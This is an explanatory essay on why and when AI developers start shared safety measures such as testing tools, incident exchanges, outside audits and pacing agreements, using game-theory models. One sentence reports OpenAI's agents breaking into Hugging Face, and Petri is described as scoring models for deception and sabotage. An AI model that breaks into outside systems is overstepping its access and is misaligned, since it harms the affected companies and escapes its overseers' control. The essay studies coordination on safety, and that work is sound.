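# Who goes first on shared AI safety measures: leadership, following and matching among AI developers

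## What is shared safety infrastructure, and why does it matter who starts it?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each does its own safety work, and most have published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards they require. But some safety work is useful mainly when competitors take part. A test result is more informative when every developer runs the same test, and if one company slows down while four others continue, the world gains very little time.

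Shared safety infrastructure means the tools, institutions and procedures for AI safety that several developers use or support, such as common tests, incident reporting or a standards body. The developer that starts it is the first mover, and it usually has to act before knowing whether others will join. Its prospects depend a good deal on what it starts, because different kinds of infrastructure distribute costs and benefits very differently.

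### Four kinds

The easiest case is a tool that one developer builds and gives away. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source toolbox for testing language models. An "auditor" model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and similar faults. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made it a major part of its checks on whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic paid to build Petri, and anyone who tests a model benefits, including rivals. Even so, Petri would have been worth building if only Anthropic had used it. Outside use also makes it a common standard for comparing models, but rivals are unlikely to trust a standard that a competitor controls. Anthropic gave neutrality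 as its reason for handing Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer in May.

Information sharing is close to the opposite case, because it needs at least two developers. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a subcommittee hearing in June that it is an industry-supported nonprofit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities (such as ways around a model's safeguards), threats (who is trying to break into models, and how) and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. The firms that benefit are the same ones that contribute money and face the awkwardness of describing their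 weak spots to competitors. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the items exchanged, and announces a trial with companies outside the Forum. The update is the Forum's account of its own programme, and it gives no counts.

In outside assessment, someone other than the developer examines its models or safety practices. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that each will have an external party assess its safety practices. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. The US government also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May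 Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports industry doubts about the centre's expertise and funding.

Much of the burden of an assessment falls on the developer, which gives up staff time and risks an embarrassing finding. A developer that takes part alone still gets an outside review of its models, but customers and regulators get less from it because they have nothing to compare it with. A company with three published faults may be safer than one that has never allowed an outside assessment. Common standards would help with this comparison, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a body to write them (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

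Agreed limits on development are the hardest kind of shared safety infrastructure. The usual proposal is pacing, which means letting AI capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow development down. A company that slows down loses revenue and competitive position, while any benefit goes to everybody, including companies that did not slow down. The signatories accept that no company can bear those losses alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports much the same view among executives. An agreement also carries a legal risk that a lone slowdown does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver from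 antitrust law to coordinate on pace, and the Center for AI Safety mentions a lawsuit that already accuses four developers of colluding to slow their products' improvement.

### Free riding

Economists' standard explanation for why things like these are underfunded is that they are public goods. A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not deplete, such as a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the idea to AI. A company pays for its own safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to free ride by letting other companies pay.

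Petri is close to a public good. The Forum's exchange is what economists call a club good. One member's use leaves no less for the others, but the Forum can exclude outsiders, so they can't free-ride.

A small example shows how free riding works. Two developers, A and B, can each join a shared scheme. A developer that joins gives up 6 units, and its joining gives each developer, itself included, a benefit of 4 units. If both join, each receives 8 and gives up 6. In the table, A's result comes first.

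| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A stays out | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B joins, A gets 2 by joining and 4 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets −2 by joining and 0 by staying out. Either way, A does better by 2 if it stays out, and B faces the same choice. So both stay out and get nothing, although both could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

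With these benefits, the dilemma arises at any cost between 4 and 8. Below 4, each developer would join whatever the other did. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others contribute. They are writing about states, but Anthropic's position with Petri looks similar. Above 8, the scheme costs more than it is worth to the two developers combined. The gap between a developer's own benefit and the total benefit grows with the number of developers. With five, one company's participation creates 20 in benefits, but that company still bears a cost of 6 for a benefit of 4.

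### When the obstacle is doubt

Now change one thing. Joining still costs 6, but the scheme produces nothing unless both developers join, in which case each gets 10.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| A stays out | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together. Neither developer can free-ride, because the scheme has no benefit until both join. If A expects B to join, A wants to join too, but it loses 6 if it joins and B does not. When the two must decide at the same time, joining makes sense for A only if it thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to join, since at 60 per cent the expected gain (0.6 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 6). Two developers that both want the scheme can therefore both stay out because each doubts that the other will join.

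Suppose instead that A goes first, publicly and in a way it cannot easily undo. In the stag hunt, B now gets 4 for joining and 0 for staying out, so it joins. A can predict this, which gives it good reason to go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 2 for joining and 4 for staying out, so it stays out and A loses 2. Setting an example gives B no reason to join in this game. Either B's payoffs have to change, or A has to make its own participation depend on B's, for example by promising to match B's safeguards.

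Some real measures involve both games. Signing up to an information exchange resembles a stag hunt, because an exchange with one member is worthless. Contributing to it afterwards is more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a member can read everyone else's warnings and keep quiet about its own failures. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself calls for clearer protections that would "enable and incentivize" sharing. Mandatory reporting has not solved this problem either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that, although several jurisdictions already require reports, the public learned of recent incidents through voluntary disclosures, independent research and government evaluators. In one of those incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

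Limiting development is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does. That description fits a developer that would use a rival's pause to pull ahead. A developer that fears the technology more than it fears losing is in a stag hunt. It would gladly slow down if the others did, and keeps going only because it doubts they will. The petition fits both games, since slowing down alone is a losing move in each. The games differ in what a developer would do once its rivals had actually slowed, and a company's own word on that is weak evidence because it has every reason to present itself as willing to cooperate.

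### Where the argument comes from

Much of this discussion goes back to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were affiliated with OpenAI. They argue that a company that spends less on safety moves faster and improves its expected place in the race to market. That worsens its rivals' expected places, which gives them a reason to cut safety too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom in the same way. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies face weaker versions of the same incentives.

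"Cooperating", for Askell and colleagues, means keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level. The companies go on competing in everything else. Write *a* for a developer's result when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it holds out while the other cooperates, and *d* when neither does. If *p* is the probability it gives to the other's cooperation, it should cooperate when

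*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The first table gives 4*p* − 2 on the left and 4*p* on the right. The left is always smaller, so no amount of trust is enough. The stag hunt gives 10*p* − 6 on the left and 0 on the right, so the left is larger only when *p* is above 60 per cent, the same threshold as before.

Five things make cooperation more attractive: more trust (*p*), a larger gain from joint cooperation (*a*), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (*b*), a smaller gain from holding out (*c*) and a worse result if everybody holds out (*d*). OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives examples. A maker of USB connectors gains little by departing from the standard, since its plugs would fit almost nothing, so *c* is low. In the American nuclear industry, *d* was bad because one plant's failure could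 hurt every operator, so after the Three Mile Island accident the industry set up and funded its own private regulator.

The letters are not equally useful in every game. If customers in the prisoner's dilemma above turn against a developer that stays out after its rival has joined, *c* falls from 4 to 1, and joining beats holding out whenever *p* is above two thirds. This turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which going first can work.

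The paper discusses the case where one company moves before another only in a footnote. When companies move in turn, general trust matters less than how likely the rival is to cooperate if the first company does, and to refuse if the first company refuses. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the rival refuses either way. But companies deal with each other for years, and a developer that refuses to cooperate now may lose its rival's cooperation later. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma something like the structure of a stag hunt. They also warn that distrust reinforces itself just as trust does.

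The paper acknowledges that its model is simple. In practice, cooperation comes in degrees, and a company can neglect safety without deciding to. The model also assumes that each company sees what the other is doing. This may be the most doubtful assumption for a first mover, since rivals cannot respond to a safeguard they cannot observe. Finally, the model assumes at least a moderate advantage in reaching the market first, though the paper concedes that latecomers often do better.

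### Competitive pressure in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the fullest recent account of this pressure and classes it as a market failure. Many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, so developers do not bear them in full. A company that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors, and one that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful company. Governments may face the same choice when they believe other countries are not adopting comparable measures. The passage is cautiously worded ("may", "risks") and describes incentives without measuring how much business careful companies have lost.

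Developers have nonetheless adopted some measures in common. Sixteen of them agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. This record does not fit very well with a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody ever joins. But publishing a policy is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model, and Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on what the common measures achieve over the long run. They cite a study that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They also report that no standardised external audits of the frameworks exist, which makes it hard for one developer to know whether another is following its own.

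## When is it worth starting alone?

A developer considering a shared testing programme can launch one now, without knowing whether any rival will join, or wait to see whether someone else launches one first. Either choice may end without a shared programme, so the developer has to compare what each is worth on average.

Launching has a cost, *c*, that the developer pays whatever happens. There is a chance, *f*, that the programme fails visibly, perhaps because its tests turn out to measure the wrong thing, and the developer then loses a further *L* in reputation and goodwill. If the programme works, the others join with probability *p*, and the developer gets *J*, the value to it of a joint programme. If they stay out, it gets only *S*, the value of running the programme solo. So launching is worth

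(1 − *f*) × [*p* × *J* + (1 − *p*) × *S*] − *f* × *L* − *c*

If the developer waits, somebody else starts the programme with probability *q*, and the developer then joins at a cost of *k*. If nobody starts it, the developer gains and loses nothing. Waiting is worth

*q* × (*J* − *k*)

These are all values to the developer making the choice. They include whatever weight it gives to public safety, so two companies can reasonably reach different answers about the same programme.

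In this example with invented numbers, *J* is 100, *S* is 15, *L* is 30, *c* is 20 and *k* is 10, and there is a 15 per cent chance that somebody else starts. Waiting is then worth 0.15 × 90, or 13.5. The table gives the value of launching.

| Chance of visible failure (*f*) | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 13.2 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.35 | −9.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 12.4 |

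With a 20 per cent chance of failure (*f* = 0.2), launching becomes better than waiting when *p* is above about 0.404. Waiting is therefore slightly better at *p* = 0.4, and launching is clearly better at 0.5. But if *f* rises to 0.35 at *p* = 0.5, the value of launching falls from 20 to about 6.9, and waiting is better again. Launching a half-built programme can therefore be a mistake even when rivals would probably join.

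The solo value also matters a great deal. If *S* were 50 instead of 15, launching would be worth 14 even if nobody joined, which beats waiting. Anthropic's Petri was probably close to this case. If *S* were −40, as it might be for a company that slows down alone and loses customers, *p* would have to reach about 0.64.

In the original example, when *p* is between about 0.21 and 0.40, launching is better than having no programme at all, but the developer still holds back because somebody else might do the work.

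### The pull-along effect

A high chance that rivals will adopt a measure is a reason to wait if they would adopt it anyway. Suppose a new law will probably push everyone into the same kind of testing, so *p* and *q* are both 0.5. Launching is then worth 20 and waiting is worth 45. Now suppose that hardly anyone would move unprompted, so *q* is only 0.05, but that a first move would bring the others in with probability 0.45. Launching is now the better choice, worth 16.6 compared with 4.5 for waiting, even though rivals are slightly less likely to join.

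The difference lies in the pull-along effect, which is the rise in the chance that others adopt a measure because one developer adopted it first. In this model it is roughly the gap between *p* and *q*. To justify launching, the gap has to be more than about 25 percentage points when *q* is 0.15, and more than about 37 when *q* is 0.5. The threshold rises because joining somebody else's successful programme is better than launching one, since the developer gets the same joint programme at a cost of 10 while somebody else pays to launch it and takes the blame if it fails.

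This makes a first mover's influence hard to judge from outside. If three companies adopt a measure within months of the first, they may be following it, or all four may be responding to the same incident or customers. A developer that attributes all of *p* to its own influence will start alone too often.

### What a first move tells rivals

Economists' best-known explanation for why one company's decision would change another's is that the decision carries information. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader whom nobody is obliged to obey can get rational people to follow her when she has reasons to mislead them. His leader knows more than her followers about how much their effort will achieve. Her own effort is better evidence of this than her word, since she might praise the project whatever she knew. As Cooper et al. (2024) summarise the idea,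 a leader's visible action can be a costly and credible signal of the returns to effort.

An example shows why the cost matters. Suppose a testing scheme either works or is useless, and only developer A knows which. Joining costs developer B 6, and a working scheme is worth 10 to each of them. B thinks the odds are even, so it expects to lose 1 on average by joining and stays out. A can say that the scheme works, but B has no reason to believe this, because A gains 3 from B's participation whether or not it works (perhaps because B's name lends A prestige).

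Now suppose A publicly spends 5 on the scheme before B decides. If the scheme works and B joins, A gets 10 + 3 − 5 = 8. If the scheme is useless and B joins anyway, A gets 3 − 5 = −2. A would therefore spend the money only if the scheme worked. B can infer this, so it joins and gains 4.

Some of this carries over well to AI. A company that has run a test on its own models for a year knows more than its rivals about whether the test finds anything. If it then pays to extend the test to the whole industry, its rivals learn something about the test's value. A public statement of support takes almost no money or effort, so rivals learn little from it.

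The leader's motive is a harder problem. Hermalin wrote about leadership within organisations, where people have at least some stake in a common result. AI developers compete, and a first mover may gain commercially from a shared measure that does little for safety, such as a test that its own models pass easily. In the example, if A's side benefit rose from 3 to 8, the signal would stop working, because A would then spend 5 even on a useless scheme. B will also have evidence from its own models, and may simply think that A is mistaken.

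Even where the theory fits, signalling may not be the main reason others follow a leader. *Leadership in Teams* describes an experiment that tested two of Hermalin's devices. In one, the follower could see how much effort the leader made. In the other, the leader could give up part of her own payoff. Leading by effort worked more through reciprocity, or repaying good treatment, than through what the effort revealed, although giving up part of the payoff could serve as a truthful signal in some conditions. People in a laboratory may well repay a stranger's generosity, but it is much less clear whether a company with investors to answer to would do the same for a competitor.

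### When going first shrinks the total

In some games, moving first makes things worse. Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods*, found that people contribute less in total to a public good when they contribute in turn than when they contribute at the same time.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can pay into a shared pool for safety tests. A would spend $10 million if B spent nothing, and B would spend $8 million if A spent nothing. Neither wants to add money once the pool reaches the amount it would have spent alone. If they choose at the same time, A spends $10 million and B spends nothing. A would like B to pay, but A can't credibly threaten to contribute nothing, because B expects A to fill the gap.

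If A moves first and can commit itself, its threat to contribute nothing becomes credible. When A contributes nothing, B responds by spending $8 million, and the pool shrinks from $10 million to $8 million. A prefers this because it gets four fifths of the tests for free. This assumes that each doubling of the pool is worth the same amount to A, as in Varian's 1990 draft, *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*. A would fund the whole pool only if B would spend less than about $3.7 million on its own.

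If B moves first, it contributes nothing and A spends 10, the same total as before. So the order does harm only when the developer that cares more about the pool goes first. Both want to go first, and Varian shows that the one that cares less would pay more to do so. Here B would pay up to about 9.8 and A up to 7.8, because free riding is worth more when the other developer spends more.

In Varian's model, the first mover gains an advantage by publicly committing to contribute little. The AI equivalent would be a company that announces a small, fixed budget for joint testing early on and makes clear that it will spend no more. Such an announcement can look like leadership even though it commits the company to little.

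If A moves first, doubt about how much B would spend can also lead A to contribute less. From A's point of view, its money is wasted if B would have filled the pool to that level anyway. If there is a 20 per cent chance that B would spend more than 8 by itself, A's best positive contribution in the example falls from 10 to 8, and A may decide to contribute nothing.

Varian also found that subsidies can solve this problem. Each contributor would rather subsidise the other's spending than spend directly, because if A offers a 10 per cent subsidy, it pays only ten cents for each dollar B gives. When both choose subsidy rates first and contribute afterwards, the only equilibrium is the total that is best for them jointly. In the example, that total is $18 million, compared with $10 million when they contribute at the same time and $8 million when A goes first. A first mover that wants others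 to contribute too might therefore do better to pay part of its rivals' costs than to spend all its money on its own contribution.

All this depends on one developer's contribution being a substitute for another's. That is a reasonable assumption for funding tests or open-source tools, where a second developer can leave the work to the first, but it fits an information exchange poorly because each company that joins makes the exchange more useful to the next.

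Gächter and colleagues ran Varian's two-person game with real people in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*. Contributing in turn lowered the total, as Varian predicted. But some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than would have been best for themselves. This led first movers to give more than the theory predicted, and the expected advantage of moving first disappeared. A later experiment, *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), let the players choose when to contribute, and they avoided the harmful order. So Varian's worst case may be rarer among people than among perfectly selfish players. It would be more likely among companies if they are less inclined than people to punish a low contribution.

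### When everyone waits

A developer that waits this year can usually still launch next year, which the formula above leaves out. In the earlier case, launching is worth 20. If a year's delay reduced that to 18, a developer that waited would gain 90 if somebody else started, and could still launch for a gain of 18 if nobody did. With *q* at 0.15, waiting is worth 28.8 on average, well above 20. Any *q* above about 3 per cent justifies a year's delay.

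But every other developer can make the same calculation. If they all wait for each other, *q* is really zero, and each would have done better to launch immediately. A developer should launch if it thinks the others will wait, and wait if it thinks one of them is about to launch, so the calculation doesn't determine which of them should go first.

In that example, each developer hopes to avoid the burden of launching. Developers can also get stuck when all of them would willingly bear it. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that an industry can stay trapped with a technical standard when a better one is available if firms are unsure about each other's preferences. They called this "excess inertia" and found that it doesn't occur when firms have identical preferences and complete information.

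In a simplified version of the problem, two developers each put a private value between 0 and 10 on a joint incident-reporting scheme, with every value equally likely. Joining reduces a developer's payoff by 4, and the scheme is worthless with only one member. There is one chance to start and then one chance to respond. A developer that values the scheme at more than 4 will join if the other has started, so a starter has a 60 per cent chance of being joined by the other.

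A developer should start only if it values the scheme at more than 8. At exactly 8, starting is worth 0.6 × 8 − 4 = 0.8. Waiting is worth the same, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the other developer will start, in which case the one that waited gains 4. A developer that values the scheme at between 4 and 8 wants it but waits. There is a 16 per cent chance that both fall in that range and a 36 per cent chance that both want the scheme, so they miss it in four out of nine of the cases where both would gain.

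Farrell and Saloner also consider how far communication can solve the problem. In this example, communication would solve it completely, because a developer that doesn't want the scheme gains nothing by pretending to want it. Real AI developers may be less candid if they would benefit from a rival going ahead alone, and antitrust law may limit what they can discuss.

A year later, Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) added another reason to wait. When an industry moves to a new standard gradually, early adopters bear more than their share of the temporary burden of being incompatible with everyone else. AI developers already have their own tests and ways of recording incidents. The first to switch to a common format must either run both systems for a while or give up comparing its new results with its old ones. Latecomers find the format already in use, which is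 one reason to expect *k* to be lower than *c*.

These papers apply best to common standards, because each firm wants to do what the others do. They apply much less well to pacing if some companies would use a rival's pause to pull ahead.

### Tipping points

When there are more than two developers, a first move can work without persuading all the others. Persuading one company may be enough if its joining leads another to join. A tipping point is the number or weight of participants beyond which the remaining developers prefer to join.

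In a hypothetical example, five developers can join an information exchange that gives each member a benefit of 4 for every other member. The developers face different costs of taking part.

| Developer | Cost of joining | Joins once this many others are in |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 2 |
| D | 11 | 3 |
| E | 15 | 4 |

Nobody gains by being the only member. But if A starts anyway, B joins, followed by C, D and E. A then gets 16 in benefits and gives up 10, so starting alone leaves it 6 ahead.

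B would be a much worse starter, although it has the lowest cost. If B starts, the others see only one member and each needs at least two, so nobody else joins. Everybody expected B to join anyway, so its going first adds nothing to the count. If A starts, B follows, and the count goes up by two. A reluctant company can therefore be a more effective first mover than an eager one.

Small changes can stop the cascade. If C's cost rises from 7 to 9, C will follow only after three others have joined. If A then starts alone, B joins but no one else does, and A is left with a loss of 6. No single developer can now get all the others to join by starting alone. A and C could do it by starting together, because B would follow them, and then D and E would too.

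Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, call the smallest group that can do this the minimum critical coalition. They show that it is also the cheapest way to move everybody to the better outcome. For a first mover, *p* therefore depends on whom it might recruit as well as how many. Recruiting C before the launch would be worth more to A than a supportive statement from B.

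*Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) gives a sufficient condition for tipping called "increasing differences", where each participant's gain from acting rises as more of the others act. An information exchange has this property, but Varian's pool of tests has the opposite one, since each contribution makes the next less necessary.

Heal and Kunreuther developed these ideas for security problems, one of which looks a lot like AI at first. *You Only Die Once* (2003) studies disasters that can happen only once and whose risk depends on what others do, as in airline security. An airline benefits less from its own precautions if a careless competitor can still expose it to the danger.

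Suppose five AI developers are in that position. Each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost every developer 100, and each can remove its own part of the risk. A developer's precautions save it 10 on average if the other four are careful, but only about 6.6 if they are careless, because there is a good chance that one of them would have caused the disaster anyway. If precautions cost 8, a developer would take them once at least two of its rivals had. Two developers that went first could therefore bring in the other three.

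The effect shrinks quickly when the risks are small. At a 1 per cent chance for each developer, the savings are 1 and 0.96, so there is hardly any range of costs in which one company's care changes another's decision. Developers also don't bear the full harm of a disaster, so they might ignore much of the loss that the effect depends on.

### Leading by example in the laboratory

Economists have tested first moves in public-goods experiments many times. In the usual design, each member of a small group gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, keeping the rest. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the members. In the version with a leader, one member, who can't give orders, contributes first, and the others see the amount before they choose.

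*Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a meta-analysis, found that having a leader significantly increased contributions. Followers gave on average about 79 per cent of what the leader gave, so leaders benefited less than followers did. Leaders usually did no worse than the average player in a group without a leader, but only a small proportion of people were willing to lead.

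In a group of four with 20 tokens each, where every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each member, everyone ends up with 20 if nobody contributes. If the leader gives all 20 and the three followers each give 79 per cent of that, or 15.8, the leader ends up with about 27 and each follower with about 31. If that ratio held at every level, the leader would get back about 1.35 tokens for each extra token given. In this group, the leader would gain from contributing whenever the followers each gave more than half as much as the leader.

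By those numbers, leaders in the experiments pull others along enough to justify going first. Players in the laboratory take their earnings home, and a leader is not harmed if someone else earned 31. An AI developer that falls behind its competitors, however, may lose customers and staff to them, so it could turn down an arrangement that benefits everyone but benefits its rivals slightly more.

The 21 per cent shortfall may also grow over time. Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021) point to experiments in which leaders behaved almost exactly like conditional cooperators, people who give what they expect others to give. Such a leader has reason to cut back if followers keep giving less. For example, if a leader starts at 20 and then matches what followers gave in the previous round, and followers always give 79 per cent of the leader's contribution, the leader's contribution falls to about 6 after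 five rounds. The benefit of leadership would then disappear without anyone openly refusing to cooperate.

A leader may not be able to repair a bad start. Gächter and Renner studied how leaders affect followers' beliefs and found a path dependency that "the leader can hardly correct". This is a reason to care about who joins a programme in its first few months, since the first mover's later decisions may have less influence.

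Charity fundraising offers some encouraging evidence. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) cites fundraising research in which larger initial gifts led to more donations afterwards, but also two earlier laboratory studies in which contributing in sequence had not increased contributions. Donors to a charity aren't competing with each other, and they often know little about how good the charity is, so an early gift can tell them something. AI companies are rivals and usually have their own experts, so they may learn less from another company's first move.

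Consequences for those who don't follow seem to matter more than the leader's example. Eichenseer reports that leadership works better when combined with rewards and punishments, and less well when the role of leader changes hands often. In controlled experiments by Gürerk and colleagues, rewards and punishments increased contributions more than leading by example did, and once they were available, adding a leader's example brought no further improvement. An AI developer has few ways to punish a competitor and little reason to reward one, but its customers and governments have more of both. A first mover that persuades a large buyer to require outside testing from every supplier probably does more for *p* than one that publishes its own results and hopes others will follow.

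## If the leading developer slows down, will its rivals?

Slowing down is the hardest measure for a developer to start alone, so much depends on how its rivals respond. Soon after Amodei publicly called for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) whether two companies that care only about profit could keep to a safe speed without government enforcement. In their model, the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is and, over a middle range of danger, on what each company expects the other to do.

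### Two firms and a rising threshold

At every moment, each firm in the model chooses how fast to develop, from speed 0 (pausing) to speed 1 (racing). Its capability is everything it has built so far. The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm is pacing when it is on the threshold and develops at speed *g*.

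A disaster cannot happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. While either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, and it stays the same or rises as that distance grows. If a firm pauses above the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up.

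Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits of exp(α*A* − β*B*) at each moment, so its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose both firms are on the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), since it gains from its own extra progress but loses from its rival's. But a firm deciding by itself whether to race takes its rival's speed, and therefore the harm from it, as given. For that firm, racing adds (1 − *g*)α to profit growth.

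The firm has to weigh these gains against the hazard, which may rise as the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh therefore convert it into an effective hazard, the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. They then look for Markov equilibria, which are pairs of plans that meet two conditions. Neither firm would gain by changing only its own plan, and the plans depend only on where the two firms and the threshold are now.

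| Effective hazard | Is joint pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing whatever happens an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | No | Yes |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Yes | No |

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, permanent joint pacing fails because either firm can race and guarantee itself at least the payoff it would get if both raced. The racing firm's own position determines the hazard, and a slower rival only raises its profits. Fudenberg and Koh also consider plans in which firms punish any past departure from pacing by racing permanently, but if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, these plans sustain pacing only under the same condition as before.

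Above the upper cutoff, a leader loses more from the danger than it would by slowing down alone. It therefore gains by slowing down briefly before it resumes racing, even against a rival that always races.

The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so expectations matter over a wider range of hazards when a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not slow down. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level with each other pause if they are a little above the threshold but race if they are far above it, because by then they would lose too much by waiting for safety. Two firms that are willing to pause may therefore still race if they don't pause early enough.

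### One slowdown, two outcomes

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of the middle range, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and *g* is 1/2. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever from a tie on the threshold is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448. Both firms would be about 16 per cent better off if they both paced.

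Suppose one firm is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind, so the leader earns about 35 per cent more. If the leader slows to speed 0.5 while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profits stay flat during this time, because its own progress raises them at a rate of 2 × 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1 × 1. After discounting, this period is worth 0.1504 to the leader. The value of whatever follows, measured from the moment the rival catches up, is discounted to about 55 per cent.

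If the rival keeps racing once it has caught up, the leader will race too. The rest is then worth 0.55 × 0.3448, or about 0.1892, which brings the total value of slowing down to 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 the leader would have got by never slowing down. But if the rival starts pacing when it catches up, the rest is worth about 0.2195 and the total is 0.370, so the leader does better by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh report the total of 0.3396, and the 0.370 follows from their formulas.

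The leader does the same thing in both cases. The rival does too for the first 0.2 units of time, because even a rival that intends to pace will race until it has caught up. It has good reason to, since a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to slow down. But this means the leader can't tell from the rival's early behavior which kind of rival it has.

In this example, slowing down is worthwhile for an unsure leader if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to pace. This threshold is lower than the 60 per cent in the earlier stag hunt because a failed attempt reduces the firm's value by only about 1.5 per cent, while a successful one increases it by about 7 per cent.

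Those figures hold only when the lead is small. A developer with a larger lead has more room to slow down but may have less reason to, because the lead takes longer to give up and is worth more while it lasts. Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, where the leader earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival, slowing down immediately is worth less than racing, even if the rival is certain to pace after catching up.

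The model may also understate the danger while the rival is catching up. A follower that races below the threshold creates no danger in the model, but real companies that have fallen behind may cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that both a player's position in the race and its opponent's behaviour mattered. This is fairly weak evidence about AI companies, because the findings came from exploratory analyses and the experiment used private risks instead of a shared disaster.

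### Hidden models

In the analysis so far, each firm can always see the other's capability. Real developers have internal models that their competitors haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

Both firms now pace until one sees that the other has gone too fast, and then both race. If the lag is *L*, a firm that cheats can race for *L* units of time before its rival notices. By then the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps because neither firm can go faster than speed 1.

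Suppose that the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers are the same as before. Cheating is then worth

0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4*L*)

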